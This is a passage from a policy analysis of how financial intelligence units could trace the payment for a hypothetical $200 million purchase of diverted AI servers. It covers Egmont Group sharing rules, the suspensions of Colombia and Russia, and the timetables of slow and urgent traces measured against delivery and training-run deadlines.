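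- **A neighbour's records.** If the buyer's money passed through Hong Kong or Singapore, the FIU there can supply the sender's name and account number without any help from the buyer's country.
- **Legal assistance.** The United States and China have a treaty on criminal matters. But a Chinese law of 2018 forbids people and organisations in China to give evidence to foreign criminal authorities without the government's approval.
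- **Pressure on banks.** American authorities can subpoena a foreign bank that holds an account at an American one. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld contempt findings against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records about a Hong Kong company. Investigators suspected the company of being a front for North Korea.

The last option is powerful, but only the United States can use it on this scale, because so much trade is in dollars. It is also slow and likely to annoy the other government.

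In the invented purchase, getting no answer from A would at first do less harm than getting no answer from C. B's bank already knows who sent the $200 million, and B can stop the payment without learning more about the buyer. The investigators need C to find the distributor and the shipment. A becomes essential only after delivery, when the servers are inside its borders.

### Refusal and consent

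Under the Principles, members may not use bank secrecy as a reason to refuse a request. They also may not refuse merely because the request also involves tax or because the requesting unit is a different kind of body. An ongoing inquiry in the receiving country justifies refusal only if answering would impede it. C may refuse if B cannot keep the information safe or rarely helps in return, but it must justify any refusal.

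The rules on passing information to the police give a reluctant government more room to refuse. C can withhold consent if disclosure would be "clearly disproportionate to the legitimate interests" of a person or of C's own state. A government that earns a lot from the server trade could interpret that phrase broadly, although its FIU would have to explain the refusal to B and might have to answer a formal complaint.

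Consent matters to most members because few can act on intelligence themselves. Of the 139 financial intelligence units that answered the Egmont Group's 2025 survey, 102 are administrative offices and only 18 are purely law-enforcement bodies.

C's permission also covers only the agreed purpose. If C's FIU supplies the reseller's bank statements for a fraud inquiry, B's export-control agency cannot use them to blacklist the reseller unless C agrees. FIUs that give other agencies direct access to their databases, as AUSTRAC does, must store foreign material so that only people the sender has approved can open it.

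### Colombia's two years without the Secure Web

Colombia lost access to the Egmont Secure Web after its government ignored these limits. In September 2024 Gustavo Petro, then the country's president, publicly revealed confidential financial intelligence from Israel about the purchase of the spyware Pegasus. On 23 September the heads of the other FIUs confirmed that they had cut off Colombia's access. Franków-Jaśkiewicz (2024), in *Statement by the Chair of the Egmont Group on FIU Colombia*, called this an emergency measure and stressed that units must stay free of political interference.

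Colombia remained a member, but its FIU, the UIAF, could no longer request or share intelligence over the network. To regain access, it had to agree on an action plan on data protection and confidentiality. As part of the remedy, the Ministerio de Hacienda y Crédito Público's *Decreto 435 de 2026* (2026), issued in April, allows the UIAF to give a foreign unit's information only to recipients whom that unit has authorised. To share it with anyone else on grounds such as national security or human rights, the UIAF must ask the sender, explain why, and wait for approval.

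UIAF (2026) reported that it had completed the plan. On 20 October 2026, Semana's *Colombia recuperó el acceso al intercambio de datos del Grupo Egmont* (2026) reported that the connection was working again. The interruption had lasted almost 25 months.

The case is a fairly encouraging sign of the network's discipline. The members acted within weeks, and Colombia changed its rules to return. According to Comsure's *Egmont Group Suspends Russia Over War in Ukraine*, the group also suspended Nigeria's unit in 2017 for leaking other units' intelligence and lacking independence, and El Salvador's in 2018 for a similar lack of autonomy. Both have since rejoined.

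But suspension also hurts the members that impose it, because they lose the suspended country's help. Colombia is on no known chip route, but if a minister in a major transit state published a foreign FIU's file on a chip reseller, the other members would have to choose between overlooking the leak and losing one of the most useful sources on the trade. A minister could easily be tempted to publish such a file, since it might embarrass a rival power or a well-known company.

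### Russia's suspension

The Egmont Group suspended Russia's membership, not just its access to the network, on 18 October 2023 and set no end date. Franków-Jaśkiewicz (2023) explained that the position of Rosfinmonitoring, the Russian FIU, on its government's actions had severely eroded trust. Members had already removed Rosfinmonitoring from leadership posts and barred it from hosting meetings or attending them in person, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement from Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence Brian Nelson* (2023).

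Apart from the war, there were also complaints about Rosfinmonitoring's requests. In the newspaper-style comment *Right decision to suspend Russia from Egmont*, Znotina, a former head of Latvia's FIU, described them as political and aimed at opponents. Rosfinmonitoring replied in a statement carried by the state news agency TASS that the suspension had no legal basis and broke the group's charter. Russia's ambassador in Washington warned that the Russian unit would have to pause some international work (*Ambassador Anatoly Antonov’s answer to a media question*, Russian Embassy in Washington, 2023).

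There is no public sign that the group has lifted the suspension, though its 2024–2025 annual report still lists Rosfinmonitoring as a member. FATF also suspended Russia in February 2023. But Russia chairs the Eurasian Group, a regional counterpart of FATF, for 2026–2027, according to the Eurasian Group's bulletin. Its members include China, India and several Central Asian countries, so Russia still has regular contact with the authorities of some countries through which controlled electronics have reached it.

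### Why a transit state might help, or might not

An FIU that is legally able to answer a request may still not try hard. Sceptics argue that transit states profit from the trade. Resellers, warehouses, freight firms and data centres bring business and jobs, and an eager investigation could drive them to a neighbouring country. The buyers have not harmed the transit state. Many governments also see the American rules as one country's policy against a rival, and would rather not take sides between their two largest trading partners. Singapore's government told its parliament in early 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export measures, although it would not tolerate deception.

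The opposing view is that transit states have more to lose by being unhelpful. They need access to dollars, which the United States can restrict, and several want American chips for their own data centres. Malaysia announced its permit rule within days of press reports that Washington was considering new limits on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The timing suggests the threat mattered, though Malaysia may have had other reasons.

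Governments also care about their standing with FATF, which gives them a reason to answer requests from abroad. The United Arab Emirates spent two years on FATF's "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring and came off it in February 2024 after promising, among other things, to seek more legal help from other countries. Thailand is one of three countries that will take part in FATF's meetings as guests from October 2026, as O'Donoghue reports for the trade publication AML Intelligence.

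The second view probably describes individual requests better. An FIU gains little by ignoring a specific question about one reseller, and its answer seldom becomes public. The first view better explains why transit states rarely look for diverted chips themselves. Governments that fear American pressure have a reason to act on the cases Washington raises, but little reason to volunteer others that might make their country look like a smuggling hub.

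Hong Kong is the hardest of the six to predict. Its FIU includes both police and customs officers, which would suit a chip case well, and its law defines predicate offences broadly. But its government rejects unilateral sanctions, and the likely buyers are on the mainland. A request about a lie to a supplier would have a much better chance than one about an American licence.

### Proliferation finance as a model

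All of this concerns today's national controls. A future international limit on frontier AI would need its own legal support, and the nearest existing model is the set of rules on financing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

FATF's Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze, without delay, the assets of people and companies that the UN Security Council has listed over weapons proliferation. The lists concern North Korea and Iran. A bank that finds a listed name must freeze the account without proof of a predicate offence or any other crime. This would remove the legal difficulty for chips, since C's banks would have to stop a listed buyer's payment even if C's government disagreed with the policy.

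FATF's own review suggests that the rules work poorly in practice. Its June 2025 report, *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes*, found that only 16 per cent of the countries assessed had earned one of the top two grades for applying these sanctions. The report sorts evasion methods into four groups: intermediaries, hidden company ownership, virtual assets, and shipping. The buyer in the invented purchase uses the first two. A freeze applies to listed names, and the buyer can register a new front company faster than diplomats can list it.

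The model also depends on agreement in the Security Council. Russia's veto in 2024 ended the mandate of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. Russia and China dispute the return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025. Russia, China or the United States could veto any list of AI violators, so a company close to one of them would probably never appear on it.

### What a limit on AI development would have to change

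A treaty that required each signatory to criminalize violations under its own law would help trace payments more than a list of names would, because B's request would no longer depend on an American rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a requirement. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, similarly obliges every state to control exports of weapons-related goods and the funds that pay for them.

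FATF could then add the new offence to its list of predicate offences. It clarified the list in October 2021 by spelling out which crimes count as environmental crime. The addition would extend the standard to countries that had not signed the treaty, because FATF and its regional bodies assess more than 200 jurisdictions. However, FATF decides by consensus, so the change would need the support of the same large countries that had to agree on the treaty.

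The treaty would also have to deal with countries that have little AI to regulate at home. Singapore faced a similar problem with environmental crime. It has no mines, so illegal mining abroad had no obvious equivalent in its law. In 2024 its parliament allowed money-laundering cases based on serious environmental crimes abroad, even where Singapore has no matching offence. Countries without advanced data centres could pass the same kind of law for AI, since a buyer of diverted hardware might choose to use their resellers and banks.

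A shared offence would not give the countries' financial intelligence units (FIUs) a way to exchange information. China is not in the Egmont Group and Russia is suspended from it, yet a limit on frontier AI would mean little without China and might well need Russia. The signatories could create their own network or commit to bilateral agreements between their FIUs. Either would be easier than settling Taiwan's place in the Egmont Group, and neither should depend on members' opinions of each other's foreign policy.

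An international inspectorate would be a third party under the Principles, so an FIU would need separate permission for each disclosure to it. Signatories could solve this by consenting in advance to disclosures about suspected violations. Some would hesitate, because an inspectorate would have staff from many governments, and Colombia's partners lost control of a file through just one head of state.

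The largest remaining gap would be countries that stayed outside. A buyer could look for a reseller in one of them, and its FIU, much like C's now, would receive a request about conduct that its own law permits.

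## How long would a trace take, and would that be soon enough?

The FIU in C may be willing to help and still answer after the servers have reached A. A rough timetable for the invented purchase, based on legal deadlines, real cases and some guesses, suggests that the trace would take about 200 days if everyone works at an ordinary pace. By then the servers would have been in A for five months. If the bank and the FIUs treat the case as urgent, the trace would take about 18 days and end four weeks before the servers arrive. Both estimates depend heavily on the guesses, because authorities publish very little about how long these steps take.

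### How soon a bank must report

| Country | Deadline for reporting a suspicion |
|---|---|
| United States | 30 calendar days after the bank detects the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect |
| Australia | Three business days, or 24 hours for suspected terrorist financing |
| Singapore | Five business days in ordinary cases, one if the case involves sanctions |
| Malaysia | The next working day after the bank's compliance officer confirms the suspicion |
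| United Kingdom | As soon as practicable |

The Australian periods come from *Are you submitting reports to AUSTRAC within the required timeframes?* (2025), an article by the compliance firm Sophie Grace. According to the article, AUSTRAC had recently fined several money-transfer firms and cryptocurrency exchanges between A$75,120 and A$187,800 for reporting late.

Singapore and Malaysia, which both appear in the chip cases, give banks much less time to report suspicions than the United States does. But an American bank may file on the first day, and it should telephone the authorities if a case can't wait. All these periods start when the bank becomes suspicious or detects something odd, so a bank whose software reviews the month's payments at the end of the month could meet a three-day deadline and still report the front company four weeks after the money left.

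Australian banks and money-transfer firms must also report every international transfer within ten business days, whether or not it looks suspicious. If B had such a rule, its FIU would have a record of the $200 million within about two weeks, even if nobody at the bank noticed anything. An analyst would still have to pick it out from all the legitimate transfers.

### Waiting for a reader

A filed SAR may wait a long time before anyone reads it. FinCEN produced about 540 analytical reports in fiscal year 2025, or one for every 8,900 SARs it received. Investigators and officials at other agencies do most of the reading, and they searched FinCEN's database more than 63.9 million times that year. A SAR about a front company would therefore usually stay unread until somebody searched for a name in it.

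In 2023, FinCEN gave banks a key term to include in SARs about export-control evasion, which can shorten the wait considerably. An analyst who searched for it every morning would find a new SAR the day after the bank filed it. It is not public whether anyone does this.

FinCEN can also ask banks across the United States whether they have an account or a transaction for a named suspect. It made 1,065 of these requests in fiscal year 2025, covering 6,883 subjects, and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject. Banks normally have two weeks to respond. If the reseller or the distributor banked in the United States, this would probably be the quickest way to find its accounts, but the law allows these requests only in cases of suspected terrorism or money laundering.

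### How long foreign FIUs take to answer

The Egmont Group's Principles encourage members to send at least an interim reply within 30 business days, which is six weeks. The group's annual figures count requests but not response times. FATF's evaluators sometimes collect response times, but they visit each country only once in several years, so a figure may predate changes in a unit's staff and software. For the places on the chip route, 30 business days is a better basis for planning than any average, though a slow unit can take longer.

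FinCEN's annual counts don't show how quickly it answers requests. It received 1,131 requests from foreign FIUs in fiscal year 2025 and sent 1,115 responses, so its backlog can hardly have grown. But a unit that keeps up with new requests can still be slow. FinCEN's total works out to about 93 responses a month. If it started the year with 280 unanswered requests and dealt with them in order, each new request would wait about three months, and the annual totals would be the same.

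An urgent request can skip such a queue only if the receiving unit sorts requests by urgency, and some units in the Egmont Group's 23-jurisdiction comparison have no method for doing so. Putting a missing memorandum of understanding in place could take even longer. Members are still signing these memoranda, including seven at Egmont Group meetings in January 2026.

On 23 October 2026 the Egmont Group published "Reaching New Speed in FIU-to-FIU Information Sharing", a notice about its chair's part in the GCFFC's Vilnius summit, which had faster exchange between FIUs on its programme. The notice doesn't appear to introduce a new procedure or deadline, so the encouragement to reply within 30 business days still stands.

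A 2024 EU directive, which member states must apply from July 2027, generally gives an FIU five working days to answer another EU unit if it already has the information or can look it up directly, and ten in exceptional cases. The draft rules on automatic cross-border reports, which International Adviser describes, would also remove the wait for an analyst in B to decide whether to tell C. If B, C and D were all in the EU, the timetable could be several times shorter than the one suggested in the Egmont Group's Principles.

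### The purchase on a calendar

Suppose the buyer's $200 million reaches the front company on Monday, 4 January 2027.

| Date | Day | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 0 | The front company in B receives the money | Start |
| 6 January | 2 | It pays the reseller in C | Hao Global passed on its deposit in two days |
| 8 January | 4 | The reseller pays the distributor in D | Assumption, same pace |
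| 19 February | 46 | The servers reach A | Assumption of six weeks |
| 10 March | 65 | Training starts | xAI's 19 days, explained below |

Swift, the network that carries most international payment messages, says that 90 per cent of payments on its network reach the recipient's bank within an hour.

Operation Gatekeeper suggests a delivery time of roughly six weeks, since the smugglers' chips were moving within a month or two of each order. Delivery takes much longer when chips are scarce. UBS analysts estimated in early 2024 that H100 buyers were waiting three to four months, and had earlier waited up to eleven. A shortage therefore gives investigators more time to trace the payment before delivery, provided the buyer pays when ordering.

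The installation time is based on a legal project. Nvidia says that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started training 19 days after the first rack of servers entered its Memphis data centre, which then had 100,000 Nvidia chips. The invented buyer has far fewer chips to install but can't ask the manufacturer for help. The 19 days also apply only if the building, power and cooling are ready when the servers arrive. Otherwise, installation could easily take months, and the authorities would have that much longer to trace the payments.

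### A training run of 10^26 operations

The last deadline is the end of the training run, which depends on the run's size. A run of 10^26 operations is a useful example because California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above that figure. It also lies between the limits of 10^25 and 10^27 in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues assumes that an H100 works at its full rated speed, about 10^15 operations a second. Real runs are slower, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from each other. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 30.84 million hours of H100 time. That gives the actual speed of each chip:

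3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (30.84 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second

This is about a third of the rated speed. At Meta's rate, the 6,400 chips in the invented purchase would together perform about 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 530 days.

| Size of run | 6,400 H100s at full rated speed | 6,400 H100s at Meta's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 1.8 days | 5 days |
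| 10^25 operations | 18 days | 53 days |
| 10^26 operations | 183 days | 530 days |

Few buyers would want to wait 530 days. To finish in 13 weeks at Meta's rate, a buyer would need about 37,000 H100s, or about six orders of the invented size. At the draft treaty's price of roughly $31,000 a chip, they would cost nearly $1.2 billion. They would draw about 37 megawatts, well above the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably find a data centre.

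A frontier model could need fewer than 10^26 operations, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Newer chips also do more work than the H100. If a buyer could match a 10^26 model with 10^25 operations, the 6,400 chips would finish in 53 days. A fixed limit therefore leaves authorities less time each year to find a model of a given ability.

### A trace at the ordinary pace

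In the slow version, the bank in B notices the front company's payment as it leaves on 6 January but files its STR on the last day American law would allow. The FIU then asks its three foreign counterparts one after another.

| Step | Calendar days | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| The front company pays the reseller | 2 | 6 January (day 2) |
| The bank in B files its STR | 30 | 5 February (day 32) |
| An analyst opens the STR | 28 (a guess) | 5 March (day 60) |
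| The analyst checks local records | 14 (a guess) | 19 March (day 74) |
| The FIU in C answers | 42 | 30 April (day 116) |
| The FIU in D answers | 42 | 11 June (day 158) |
| The FIU in A answers | 42 | 23 July (day 200) |

The 42 days are the Principles' 30 business days, assuming no public holidays. The total of 200 days is not the worst case, because the table assumes a complete reply within 42 days, whereas the Principles also accept a partial or negative one. The table also leaves out the time that police or customs would need to act on the answers.

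### An urgent trace

In the fast version, the authorities have already told the bank in B how to recognise a front company buying servers. The rest of the timeline rests on the favourable assumptions that the bank reports on the same day, an analyst reads the STR the next morning, and foreign FIUs answer in five business days.

1. **6 January (day 2).** The front company orders the payment to the reseller. The bank holds it and files an STR at once.
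2. **7 January (day 3).** The FIU in B suspends the payment. It sends spontaneous disclosures to A and C, followed by requests marked urgent.
3. **14 January (day 10).** A and C answer. C's answer shows that the reseller usually buys from the distributor in D.
4. **15 January (day 11).** B sends a disclosure and an urgent request to D.
5. **22 January (day 18).** D answers, and B can compare the order and its end-user statement with the real buyer.

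B can't write to all three countries on the first day, because it doesn't know that the distributor exists until C answers, and the Principles rule out a request to every likely country. C's FIU could save several days by writing to D itself, if B consented in advance to C sharing B's information. A trace that starts from both ends would be faster still, since a distributor in D that had doubts about the sale could name the reseller on the day of the order.

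Completing a trace in five business days is optimistic but plausible. The EU will soon require its FIUs to provide much of the information they already hold within that time, and the fraud programmes described below often take less.

### Can the bank hold the money that long?

The hold matters more than the trace for the earliest deadline, and laws limit how long a hold can last. The EU's 2024 directive generally lets an FIU suspend a transaction for up to ten working days. A suspension that began on 7 January would end on 21 January, the day before D's answer. C's answer would arrive in time and might be enough to justify a court order.

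British law allows a longer hold. A bank that suspects a payment can ask the NCA for consent to make it, and the agency has seven working days to refuse. If it refuses, the bank must wait another 31 calendar days. A bank that asked on 6 January and was refused on 15 January could pay after 14 February. At the ordinary pace, C's answer to a request sent on 7 January would arrive on 18 February, four days too late. A court can extend the wait by up to 186 days, but the NCA would have to persuade a judge without C's answer.

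Holding an honest customer's payment is also expensive. At 4 per cent interest, delaying $200 million costs about $22,000 a day, and the customer may lose the order. Banks and FIUs would be reluctant to hold hundreds of payments because of a warning sign that is usually wrong. They would probably hold a payment only when they had a second piece of evidence, such as a doubt from the supplier.

If the bank in B files on 6 January but lets the payment go, C's FIU would have about a day to stop the reseller from paying the distributor, and would almost certainly fail. With an urgent trace, the distributor could still hear of the problem on 15 January, five weeks before the servers would reach A, and refuse to ship them.

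### Which delays matter most

The slow trace takes 200 days. Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals.

| Change to the slow version | New total |
|---|---|
| Every foreign FIU answers in five business days | 95 days |
| B writes to A and C on the same day | 158 days |
| The bank files its STR at once | 170 days |
| An analyst opens the STR on the day it arrives | 172 days |
| B skips its local checks | 186 days |

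Foreign FIUs' response times affect the total most, which supports the case for reforming how FIUs exchange information. But even with quick answers, the trace takes 95 days, and the servers reach A on day 46. No single improvement in the table would make the trace fast enough to stop them.

Delays inside B are also substantial. If the bank and the FIU in B worked as they do in the fast version, but C answered at the ordinary pace, C's reply would arrive on day 45, one day before the servers reach A and 71 days sooner than in the slow version. B's government can save this time by itself, with a briefing, a key term and an analyst who looks for it, but it depends on C for a faster answer.

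Both timetables assume that the bank notices the front company when the company pays the reseller. This is the weakest assumption, because there is little public evidence about banks noticing chip purchases. If the bank notices nothing, the trace starts only when someone else reports a suspicion.

### The two traces against the deadlines

| Deadline | Day | Slow trace (day 200) | Urgent trace (day 18) |
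|---|---|---|---|
| The distributor receives the money | 4 | Missed | Met only if the bank or FIU in B holds the payment |
| The servers reach A | 46 | Missed by 154 days | Met with 28 days to spare |
| A run of 10^24 operations ends | 67 to 70 | Missed | Met |
| A run of 10^25 operations ends | 83 to 118 | Missed | Met |
| A run of 10^26 operations ends | 248 to 595 | Met with 48 to 395 days to spare | Met |

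The ranges come from the two chip speeds above. Only the first two deadlines matter for today's export controls, since nobody has yet set an international limit on training. A trace at the ordinary pace would be too slow to stop the purchase.

Under a future limit of 10^26, even a slow trace could finish in time if A's government had signed the treaty and was willing to enter the building. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24, the run would end less than a week after it started, so authorities would in practice have to stop the delivery.

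### How fast the same authorities stop stolen money

FIUs and police can move much faster than the slow timetable suggests. In FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, a victim of online fraud or the victim's bank complains to the FBI or the Secret Service. If the money went abroad, the agency refers the case to FinCEN, which contacts the FIU in the receiving country and asks it to stop the money under its own laws. According to FinCEN (2026), the programme has dealt with 96 foreign jurisdictions, and since 2015 it has stopped $1.8 billion and recovered more than $1 billion for 5,790 American victims.

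FinCEN says it has the best chance of recovering the money if law enforcement hears of the transfer within 72 hours. It doesn't publish a recovery rate for each day of delay, so outsiders can't tell how sharply the chance falls after that. Even with a complaint and an account number to work from, foreign partners froze only about half of the money reported in fiscal year 2025. Victims got back $95.5 million that year, or 26 per cent of the reported sum, though more may have been returned later.

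INTERPOL runs a similar system called I-GRIP, through which police forces ask each other to stop a payment. On 19 July 2024 a commodities firm in Singapore sent $42.3 million to an account in Timor-Leste after receiving an email that seemed to come from a supplier. It went to the police on 23 July, when the real supplier complained that it hadn't been paid. Singapore's police used I-GRIP, and by 25 July the authorities in Timor-Leste had found and withheld $39 million. Police later recovered about $2 million more and arrested seven people.

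The Egmont Group says its network also helped by letting the FIUs exchange information quickly. The firm had complained after four days, outside FinCEN's 72-hour window, and still recovered most of its money. The thieves had left nearly all of it in one account, but a reseller with a supplier to pay would not leave the money there.

In February 2024 the Egmont Group started its own rapid response programme for online fraud, so that members other than the United States could make such requests. The Egmont Group (2026) reports that Franków-Jaśkiewicz told a conference in Dublin that early action makes recovery significantly more likely, but it gives no rate. Taiwan belongs to the Egmont Group but not to INTERPOL, so the group's programme may be the more useful model for chips.

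Hong Kong and Singapore, both on the chip route, are particularly good at stopping payments quickly. GCFFC singles out their anti-scam centres, of the kind that Project FRONTIER+ links, where bank staff and police sit together and stop money before it leaves. An urgent request to either place would therefore reach police and banks that already know how to stop a payment within hours.

### What the victim supplies

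The fraud programmes are fast because a victim does much of the work that an FIU would otherwise have to do. FinCEN's form asks for the victim's account, the beneficiary's name, account number and bank, the date, the amount and a summary of the fraud. An FIU with these details knows which account to look at, and it doesn't need to study another country's export rules to see that something is wrong. The sending bank also wants the money back, so it will help to stop the payment.

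The invented purchase has no such victim, and everyone who handles the $200 million wants the payment to go through. A request to hold the money would come from an FIU acting on a suspicion. The hold would also be much larger than usual, exceeding the $182.2 million that FinCEN's partners froze in all of fiscal year 2025.

The distributor comes closest to being a victim, as the suppliers do in Singapore's fraud case. But the distributor has been paid, so if it complained, the FIU would have to trace the money back to whoever supplied it. In a case where a fraud victim's money has gone to a stranger, the FIU has to follow it forward. There may be nothing left to freeze, but the distributor may still have the servers.

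A rapid scheme for chips could be built around this. A seller that doubted an end-user statement would send the export-control agency the payer's name and account, the amount and the planned shipping date. The agency's FIU would then ask its counterparts to identify the source of the money before that date. The seller would have to delay the shipment for a few days, which would cost much less than a wrongly held payment. No such scheme exists for chips, and one would do little about sellers whose staff are helping the buyer, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. A future treaty could let an inspectorate file the report when the seller won't.

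### What a late trace is still good for

A trace completed after the hardware is delivered can still identify the people responsible. FATF's standards require banks to keep transaction records for at least five years, so the evidence usually lasts longer than the servers take to arrive. In the EarthMade case, Greg Lui was arrested almost two years after the last payment in the indictment. Prosecutors can also wait for formal legal assistance, which the joint guide by the Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC describes as sometimes slow and not always effective. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a foreign request for such help.

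Late identification also hurts a buyer who needs more than one order. Suppose the buyer who wants 37,000 chips places six orders of 6,400, two months apart, and the FIU in B traces the first order at the slow pace. The trace ends on day 200, between the fourth order on day 180 and the fifth on day 240. If the authorities then warn every distributor about the buyer and its middlemen, the last two orders may fail. The buyer would then have about 25,600 chips, and a run of 10^26 operations would take about 19 weeks instead of 13. That delay is modest, and a careful buyer would use a different front company for each order, but the trace achieves even less against a single purchase.

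Deterrence is a separate benefit and harder to judge. The front company's directors and the reseller probably care about prison, fines and losing their bank accounts, and they know someone might read the records in the next five years. A state buyer in A has little to fear from a foreign indictment. Later punishment is therefore more likely to make middlemen scarce and expensive than to change the buyer's mind. GCFFC notes that nobody measures the preventive effect of the anti-money-laundering system as a whole, and certainly nobody measures it for the system's small part in chip control.

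Under a treaty, identifying the buyer could also be useful after the training run had ended. Other signatories would want to know whether a private company or A's government had committed the breach, because they would respond very differently to each. Bank records showing that a state-owned lender in A had supplied the $200 million would be strong evidence that the government was responsible.
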